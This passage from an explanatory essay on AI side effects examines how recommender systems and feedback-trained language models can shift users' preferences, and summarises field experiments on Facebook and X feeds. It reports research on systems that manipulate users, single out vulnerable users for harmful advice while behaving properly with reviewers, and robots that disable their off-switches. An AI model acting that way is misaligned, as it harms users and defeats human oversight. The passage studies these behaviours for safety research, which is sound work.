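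Such questions help people use knowledge they already have or can easily get. Before banning carrier bags, a government could have asked shoppers what they did with old ones and learned that many lined their bins with them. But a team that doesn't know its customers sleep on the floor is unlikely to list hair getting caught as a hazard of its vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian and colleagues give cultural differences between developers and users as one reason side effects appear only after release. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, are meant to work without a complete list of hazards.

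Simulation can find combinations of known features that people would miss. If a simulated warehouse contains boxes that the robot can push, enough trials will probably show that it can push one onto the button. But designers also build the simulator, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that it can have the same kind of gaps as the agent's own model. If pedestrians in a simulated street can't get wet, the simulation won't reveal the puddle problem.

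A simulation also covers only a limited time. One of the thirteen difficult Turing machines behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. No computer could simulate that many steps one by one, so the researchers had to prove that the machine never stops.

In a staged release, developers give the system to a few users, watch what happens and then expand its use. This can reveal problems that nobody had imagined, as happened with the seagulls in Boston. It works best when the harm is visible, quick to appear and small enough to put right. It is less suited to rare problems. If a side effect occurs once in 10,000 deliveries, a trial of 1,000 deliveries has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, but a fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a day would cause it about ten times a day.

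The first users also need to resemble the later ones. A trial of the vacuum cleaner in South Korea might have revealed the danger to people sleeping on the floor, which a much larger trial elsewhere could have missed. Effects that develop slowly, or only once millions of people use a system, may not appear in any early stage.

Developers can learn more from a staged release if they compare places that have the system with places that don't. California's local bag bans, though not designed as an experiment, let Taylor make this kind of comparison and separate the effect of the bans from other changes in sales. She found the increase in bin bag sales only because she measured those sales as well as sales of the banned product.

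A staged release also requires that people can withdraw the system if something goes wrong. If the first delivery robots disable their off-switches, the developer may be unable to end the trial. Designers therefore have to verify the off-switch before the first stage, when they know least about how the robots will behave in use.

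## How could a recommender system polarise people when none of its actions looks harmful?

Small trials can easily miss the effects of a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos that each user sees. Critics blame these systems for polarisation, in which political camps grow further apart in their opinions (issue polarisation) or come to dislike each other more (affective polarisation). Designers would struggle to find an action they could remove to prevent this, because the system only shows items to users.

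### The recommender as an agent

Recommendation is easy to describe in terms of reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) describe the usual set-up in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The state is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the item or set of items the system shows next, and the reward is a click, a "like" or time spent reading. As with the delivery robot, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

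The record doesn't contain people's reasons for clicking. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore give the user's interests a separate node in the causal diagram. The system can't observe these interests, but what it shows may change them:

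- item shown → click → reward
- item shown → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to earn its reward by the upper path, but the lower path may give it a control incentive over the user's interests, just as the delivery robot may have one over its stop. Banning items removes this incentive only if all the remaining items affect the user's interests in the same way. Many recommendation algorithms leave out the lower path by assuming that people's preferences don't change with what they see, as Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*.

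### Russell's hypothesis

In *Human Compatible*, Russell claimed that social media algorithms already exploit the lower path. He wrote that the solution to getting clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

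A recommender system could collect more clicks from a user whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of the items from each of two political sides. If she came to click on 80 per cent from one side and none from the other, her total interest in politics would be the same, but the system could show her only the side she clicks on and collect twice as many clicks.

Russell's claim is a hypothesis about real systems. It is true of a system only if extreme views make clicks more predictable, items can move people towards those views, and training picks up this delayed effect among everything else that influences clicks. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubts that current ones do. Its author expects noise, and the larger gains from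 matching people's present tastes, to swamp any gain from changing those tastes. The author also distinguishes preferences from information, since somebody who discovers a new video channel may click on its later videos without any change in what they like.

A reply mentions that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. This suggests that some real systems may have had the incentive to change people's preferences, but it isn't evidence that they did.

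### An item that pays off later

In this invented example, users click on a moderate item with probability 0.5 every time. They click on the first divisive item they see with probability 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability to 0.8 for later divisive items.

A system that makes a single recommendation does better with the moderate item, by 0.5 clicks to 0.4. Over two recommendations, the expected totals are:

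- moderate twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- divisive twice: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

Showing the divisive items now earns more clicks in total. If γ discounts the later click, this holds whenever 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, or when γ is above one third. If left-wing and right-wing users each have their own divisive items, the same policy moves the two groups further apart.

Suppose reviewers notice the divisive item and ban it. The system can still show a milder one, which users click on with probability 0.45 at first and 0.6 afterwards. Showing it twice yields 1.05 expected clicks, still more than the moderate item's 1.0. This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, and the replacement is harder to object to than the original.

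With a longer horizon, even smaller effects can increase total clicks. Over 30 recommendations, an item that loses 0.05 clicks at first more than makes up the loss if it raises the probability of each of the 29 later clicks by more than 0.05 ÷ 29, or about 0.0017, above the moderate item's 0.5. Nobody could detect such an effect by reading the item. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 1.3 million recommendations in each of two groups to detect it reliably. The system would also need a lot of data, which supports the forum author's point about noise, but large platforms collect that much quickly.

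### Three simulations

The example assumes that a divisive item changes people in a convenient way. This is hard to test on a real platform. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, explains that such experiments are expensive and may lose revenue, and that outsiders rarely have access to the data. Much of the early research therefore used simulated users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the data they later have to predict. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Their simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a type of user always increases that type's interest in similar articles. Users also visit more often if the top article interests them and less often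 if it doesn't.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the next click, so nothing in its own training rewards long-term influence. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 of these networks in parallel, with and without a selection process that replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth every ten steps. With selection, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

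Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this simulation so that users would change. They found that selection for accuracy increased the change, but only among networks that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Part of the change also happened without anyone changing their mind, because if moderates leave a platform, the remaining users are more extreme on average.

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose study first appeared in 2021, simulated political news more directly. Their recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. When left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans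 based this effect, in simplified form, on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the resulting policy had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
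2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the reverse. The policy did not change the centrist user's preferences, because no article in this simulation could. It also followed the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

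The strength of the effect is random in the study, but an invented figure shows why the strategy gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's click rate on left-wing articles by a fifth. Showing only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Four right-wing articles are enough to raise that rate to its 75 per cent maximum, so showing those four and then 26 left-wing ones gets 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks.

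The articles that polarised people came from the other side of politics. A ban on one-sided feeds would not have stopped this policy, and a political balance rule would have required some of the polarising recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour user tampering and define it by comparing whole policies. A system exploits user tampering if, in some state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. In the click example, the probability of people clicking on the divisive item would stay at 0.4 in that world, so the system would show moderate items. The definition does not refer to the content of any item, so nobody can apply it by reviewing items one at a time.

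They also found that a crude alternative policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had done best. They take this as a sign that training converges on tampering even when tampering earns little extra reward. But the alternative is not entirely harmless. About three of its ten random articles will come from the opposing side, and at the invented rate above, three are enough to raise the strong left user's click rate from 40 to 69 per cent.

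In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how designers could measure such changes before releasing a system. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences they expect the system to satisfy. Some preferences also make users' choices less random, which lets the system get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

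| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that had roughly no value by the users' original preferences. The penalised version did much better on both of the other measures but got about 30 per cent less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree.

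In practice, designers can't look up their users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to estimate them from 7,500 recorded sessions, using only what the system had shown and what users had chosen. A penalised recommender trained on this model scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, close to the 16.05 of one trained on the simulated users. Designers who use this method must still decide which changes in preferences are acceptable, though they don't have to list harmful items.

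### Language models that learn from approval

In more recent studies, the system writes a message instead of choosing an item, so its possible actions are far too numerous to list. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

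In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way. The model identified them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

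Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. This experimental result resembles the click example, where the milder item became the best choice once reviewers had banned the divisive one.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. Disinformation increased even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The percentages are relative changes, so they don't show how common disinformation was to begin with.

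### What the simulations assume about people

In the three older simulations, the researchers wrote the effect on users into the rules. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise after every exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise users, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded. The studies therefore show that if people respond in these ways, ordinary training can produce a system that learns to exploit those responses, without anybody intending it. Only field evidence could show that people do respond in these ways, or that any real platform has polarised its users.

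Simulated users usually accept whatever the system shows them, but real people may notice that their feed is changing them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions.

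Simulating users with language models removes some of the hand-written rules, because a model's reaction to a post depends on the post's wording. But researchers then have to assume that the models' simulated opinions change as people's do. The measures are also only loosely related to polarisation, since a higher click rate on left-wing articles may reflect stronger opinions, more dislike of the right or habit.

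### Short-sighted recommenders

Rewarding the system only for the next click is a simple way to remove the incentive for long-term influence. With γ at zero, the system in the click example gives the later 0.8 no weight and shows the moderate item. Most deployed recommenders already worked roughly like this, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

However, long-term objectives are also in commercial use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, that balances immediate engagement against later engagement and retention. One of the system's rewards depends on users adopting uses beyond their established interests. This objective therefore explicitly favours a change in behaviour, though towards broader interests.

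Short-sighted training removes the incentive to influence users' later behaviour, but the system can still influence it. Suppose users click on the divisive item with probability 0.55 at first, instead of 0.4. A short-sighted system shows it because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the users' later click rate still rises to 0.8. The system polarises them even though that later rise plays no part in its choice. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far.

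Two studies from 2026 found that recommendations had effects even without a long-term objective. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of language-model users with opinions between −1 and +1. The recommendations followed fixed rules, with no learning. One rule considered only how many connections two users shared, and another also favoured people with similar opinions. Average polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, and average distance from a neutral opinion were both higher with recommendations than without, by at most 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. The recommendations also gave each post more readers, so some of the increase may come from users reading more posts.

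Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used real shopping data to simulate 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, the recommenders suggested products, each buyer chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommenders on the choices. This feedback tended to narrow the range of products each buyer saw, though less in newer systems that generate a product's code piece by piece than in traditional ones that score products individually. But different buyers' recommendations also became more alike, whereas polarisation would pull groups apart, so a narrowing feed is not enough to show that a system polarises people.

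Krueger and colleagues note that removing or hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. They often prefer this to prohibition, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. An incentive to keep everyone's preferences fixed would also be a form of control.

Making a system short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Its training counted only the immediate reward, so it should never have made this trade. Ordinary learners almost never did, but many did once the researchers added the selection step with a large population. The researchers suppressed this behaviour by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collected the later reward,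 but the same remedy failed in their news simulation.

Even without selection, 10 out of 30 Q-learning agents settled into making the trade most of the time under particular starting conditions. An agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to make the trade just as the point from the previous trade arrived, and it counted that point as a reward for the new trade.

A company can reintroduce long-term optimisation through the way it chooses between recommenders. Suppose it tests ten, each trained only on the next click, and keeps the one with the most active users after three months. A recommender that happens to make people's tastes easier to satisfy is more likely to be kept, even though no engineer wrote a long-term reward.

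## Have real recommender systems increased polarisation, and what happened when feeds were restricted?

Some people expected recommender systems to polarise their users, though those who cite these systems as a warning about AI often claim that nobody did. They also often claim that the systems did polarise users, which is harder to check.

### Early warnings

In his 2001 book *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who could filter their own news would hear mostly from their own side. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser extended this worry to software that does the filtering for them, and called the result a "filter bubble". Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, summarise the argument that a system which ranks items by predicted engagement may show people mostly sources that share their views, and that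 this may polarise them. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016.

In 2018 Facebook announced, under the title "Bringing People Closer Together", that its ranking would give more weight to comments and reactions, which it considered a deeper form of engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many of both, and that the most common reaction was anger. They suggest that the change may have helped to promote hostile posts. Outsiders can't check this directly, because platforms don't fully disclose how they rank posts. But Facebook's researchers had raised similar concerns internally, according to documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021.

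These warnings point to different causes of polarisation. Sunstein and Pariser worried that people would see too much they agreed with, whereas the concern about Facebook's change was hostility towards opponents. A designer who wanted to prevent polarisation would have had to know which cause mattered, because each calls for restricting different posts.

### Three restrictions on Facebook and Instagram

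The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months. They then compared these volunteers' political attitudes with those of volunteers whose feeds stayed the same.

Three of the changes restricted the recommender's actions. The strictest put posts in chronological order, so the recommender no longer determined what came next. Another removed reshared posts, which amounts to a denylist with one entry. The mildest moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed, which discouraged showing them but still allowed it.

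In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the mildest change on 23,377 Facebook users. Software classified each user as liberal or conservative, and Facebook then demoted all content from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, not only political posts. The share of like-minded content fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The demotion couldn't be much stronger without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than sources from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

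After the election, Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and how consistently people's opinions on issues matched their political side. None changed measurably. The researchers can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) or more. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 per cent of it. They calculate that their sample could have revealed an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations.

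The result is evidence against the filter-bubble account, at least for adults who had already used Facebook for years. It also shows no sign of the backlash in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where articles from the other side made users more partisan. One likely reason for the lack of effect is that political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed.

Stricter changes to feeds did no better at reducing polarisation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no significant effect on issue or affective polarisation. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that removing reshared posts from Facebook also had no effect on polarised opinions.

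Meta complicated these comparisons by making emergency changes to its ranking around the election, while the experiments were running. In 2024 other researchers objected in a letter to Science that these changes had temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. Because Meta had assigned the volunteers at random, the comparison between the two kinds of feed is still fair for those months. But the ordinary feed may have contained less untrustworthy news than usual, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what Facebook's algorithm does in a normal year. The emergency changes could explain away the results on polarisation only if they also removed whatever had been polarising people.

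### More one-sided videos

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content. They acknowledge that increasing it might affect people more than reducing it does.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effects of more one-sided recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a website that imitated YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. The 2023 version of the paper describes a design in which participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

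Although the slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's own, they had little effect on opinions about the two issues, and the researchers found no substantial effect on affective polarisation. The recommendations did change which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site.

However, participants in the test watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on particularly susceptible people.

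They also note that observational studies had not settled the question, because viewers of extreme videos often arrive through links on other websites or already subscribe to the channels. Their existing views may therefore have led them to the videos, rather than the videos changing their views.

### Hostile posts on X

Later experiments on Twitter (now X) looked at hostility. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets for 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them in random order.

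Twitter's ranking was good at getting engagement, but the tweets it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets, those the ranking selected expressed far more anger, and users were less likely to say they wanted to see more like them.

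Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each tweet, so their study can't show whether these feelings last. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) examined feelings after a week. The researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

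The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, the first three of them without any changes. One group then saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23 per cent more. Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

- With fewer hostile posts, they rated it 2.11 degrees warmer. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06.
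- With more hostile posts, they rated it 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79.

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two results are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect people's feelings. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this may reconcile the earlier findings, since changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns that the experiment ran during a heated election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

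Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts as a whole got more than other posts. A recommender that maximises engagement could therefore spread hostility by promoting political posts in general, without ranking hostile ones above moderate ones.

### Five replacement rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension that either kept the platforms' own ranking or applied one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insulting or outraged posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that contradicted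 stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added articles from 95 credible news organisations of varied political leanings.

On average, the five replacements reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, as participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two of the five replacements had statistically significant effects individually: the one that added news, and the one that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no statistically significant effect, but the difference between the versions with and without this demotion was too small to be conclusive.

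The effect is very small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to just ahead of 51 per cent of it. Stray and colleagues examined ten main outcomes, and even if there were no real effects, at least one of ten independent tests would pass the usual significance threshold about 40 per cent of the time. The finding is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size, and because all five replacements shifted polarisation in the same direction, although their shared control group makes that agreement weaker evidence.

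The researchers expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Experiments that reorder posts can show how seeing different posts affects people, but they don't measure the effect of a platform's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. Among them, the experiment could show what happens when the algorithm is turned on, which the Facebook studies had not tested.

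Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

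A shift to the right does not increase polarisation if everybody moves the same distance. But Democrats' views hardly changed while Republicans and independents moved right, which would widen the gap between the two camps on issues. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably, so this is only suggestive evidence of issue polarisation.

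The study's data on 2,387 users' accounts may explain why turning the algorithm off did nothing. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so the chronological feed keeps showing them similar posts. A restriction may therefore come too late to reverse the effect if people have already chosen whom to follow. This could also explain the null result of the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

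A weakness of the comparison is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the majority, for example in how much they like to control what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

The three studies of X seem to conflict. If its ranking favours hostile posts, and hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, turning the ranking on should increase affective polarisation. One possible explanation is the size of the change. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts from people's feeds, which is probably a much larger change than switching between X's two feeds. Another is the length of the experiment. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which may not change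 in a few weeks.

### What else the restrictions changed

These experiments also provide something that is rare in debates about restricting AI systems, namely measurements of a restriction's side effects.

| Change to the feed | Time and activity | What people saw | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues | Much less of both | More political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in political knowledge |
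| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues | No significant change in time spent | Uncivil content down from 3.15% to 2.81%, content from repeated sources of misinformation down from 0.76% to 0.55% | People interacted more often with the like-minded posts they still saw |
| Chronological order on X, Gauthier and colleagues | Slightly less engagement, not significant | More than twice as many posts from news organisations, fewer from activists | No significant change in well-being |
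| Fewer hostile posts on X, Piccardi and colleagues | No significant change | 91% fewer hostile posts | Less anger and sadness while reading, but no lasting change |
| Five replacement rankings, Stray and colleagues | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X | More constructive posts, posts with appeal to both parties, or news, depending on the ranking | Slightly worse experiences, slightly more trust in other people, no change in news knowledge |

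Chronological order reduced incivility on Facebook but increased untrustworthy content. The algorithm had probably been limiting some of that content, so replacing the algorithm also removed a safeguard. The delivery robot's ban had the same kind of flaw, because it stopped the robot from repairing its own off-switch.

Removing reshares reduced the amount of untrustworthy content people saw, but it also reduced the amount of political news, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. A rule against reshares can't target only the untrustworthy content, because it filters posts by how they reached the user, not by what they contain.

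When Facebook demoted like-minded sources, users saw fewer of their posts but were more likely to click on, like or comment on each one. Total interaction with those sources still fell, so users offset only part of the restriction's effect, as happened with California's bag bans.

The effects of the ranking that added news differed even more clearly from its purpose. Its designers meant it to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it didn't measurably do so. It did reduce affective polarisation, which was the aim of the other four rankings. It also made people's experience of social media slightly worse, perhaps because negative news is unpleasant or because the added articles came from accounts they didn't follow.

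A recommender that follows people's stated wishes can have side effects too. Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets they had collected by whether users said they wanted to see them. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. The share of tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same.

The most drastic restriction is to remove the recommender together with the rest of the platform. Researchers have paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But a later deactivation experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found both effects, so people who give up Facebook may feel better but know less about politics. Participants also lost contact with friends, groups and news pages, so we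 can't tell from the results how much of the change is due to the recommender.

### What an experiment on individuals can miss

People who think recommender systems polarised society can object that these experiments were too short and too narrow. This objection has some merit, for two reasons.

Slow effects are hard to detect in a few months. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings for their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 points a year on the 100-point thermometer over the last four decades. If recommender systems had caused all of the recent growth, and removing them stopped it at once, people without a recommender would differ from the rest by 0.15 points after three months. Piccardi and colleagues' confidence intervals were about 4 points wide, far too wide to detect this. Even Nyhan and colleagues' sample would probably have been too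 small. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, a change of 1.5 points corresponded to 0.027 standard deviations on the index, so 0.15 points would be about 0.003, far less than 0.019.

Experiments that change only some people's feeds also can't detect society-wide effects, because those effects reach both groups. Suppose engagement-based ranking rewards politicians for angry posts, and the angrier politics that follows makes everyone, including people who never use social media, dislike the other party by 5 points more. Researchers then move half of their volunteers to a chronological feed. Both halves still live with the angrier politicians, so both have the extra 5 points, and the measured difference is zero. The experiment correctly measures the effect of changing one person's feed, but it can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed.

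Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects. Milli and colleagues point out that these effects reach even the baseline in these studies, because a chronological feed contains posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment, run away from any live platform, that was meant to capture some of this feedback. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarised and increased the consumption of extreme items. This makes the mechanism more credible but does not show how strong it is on a real platform.

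None of this shows that recommenders have large effects that are slow or society-wide. Recommenders could also be making people more tolerant, but too slowly for a three-month experiment to detect, and any society-wide effects could be small. If missing evidence counted in favour of the claim, no result could count against it.

The timing also limits how much recommenders can explain. Affective polarisation in the United States was already rising in the 1980s, long before ranked feeds existed, so something else must have started it. Recommenders may have sustained or accelerated the rise. To find out, researchers would need to compare whole communities, for example by changing the feeds of everyone in some towns and not in others, and follow them for years. That would require a platform's cooperation.

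### How well the example supports the argument

The field evidence only partly supports using recommender systems as an example of harm from actions that each look harmless. The best match is the shift in opinion among X users. The algorithm showed them somewhat more posts from activists, and they chose to follow some of those activists. A reviewer who looked at these posts one at a time would have found mostly ordinary political speech. But users' opinions on issues changed only modestly over seven weeks, and it's uncertain whether the change moved the two camps apart.

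The example works less well for affective polarisation, because designers could describe at least some of the harmful actions in advance, and a restriction based on that description did what they hoped. The posts that made people colder towards the other party were recognisably hostile, and a language model given a written description could identify them about as reliably as trained people agree with each other. Demoting those posts made people slightly less cold towards the other party.

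Some people did foresee the danger, but the example shows that a correct general warning may not tell designers what to restrict. Someone at Facebook who took the filter bubble seriously would have reduced like-minded content, but when Nyhan and colleagues did that, polarisation didn't measurably change. Designers would have needed to know which posts affected polarisation, and researchers only began to find out by experimenting on real feeds.

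The claim that recommender systems polarised society is therefore not established well enough for AI designers to draw lessons from it. The side effects of restricting feeds support the argument better, because experiments measured them directly. Switching Facebook to chronological order to calm political conflict would have had no measurable effect on polarisation over three months, and would have shown people more untrustworthy content.

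## What can be done when the harmful actions cannot be listed?

A company that wants its users' politics to be calmer has to find out which posts inflame them before it can restrict any. Several proposals for controlling agents avoid the need for a list of harmful actions by changing the agent's goal or how it chooses. Designers still have to specify something in advance, such as a part of the world the agent should not exploit, or a standard for measuring the changes it causes.

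### Compensating the robot for a stop

The delivery robot disables its stop mechanism because it loses points when it is stopped. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed removing that loss, an idea called utility indifference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a varying correction term that keeps the expected values of staying on and shutting down equal.

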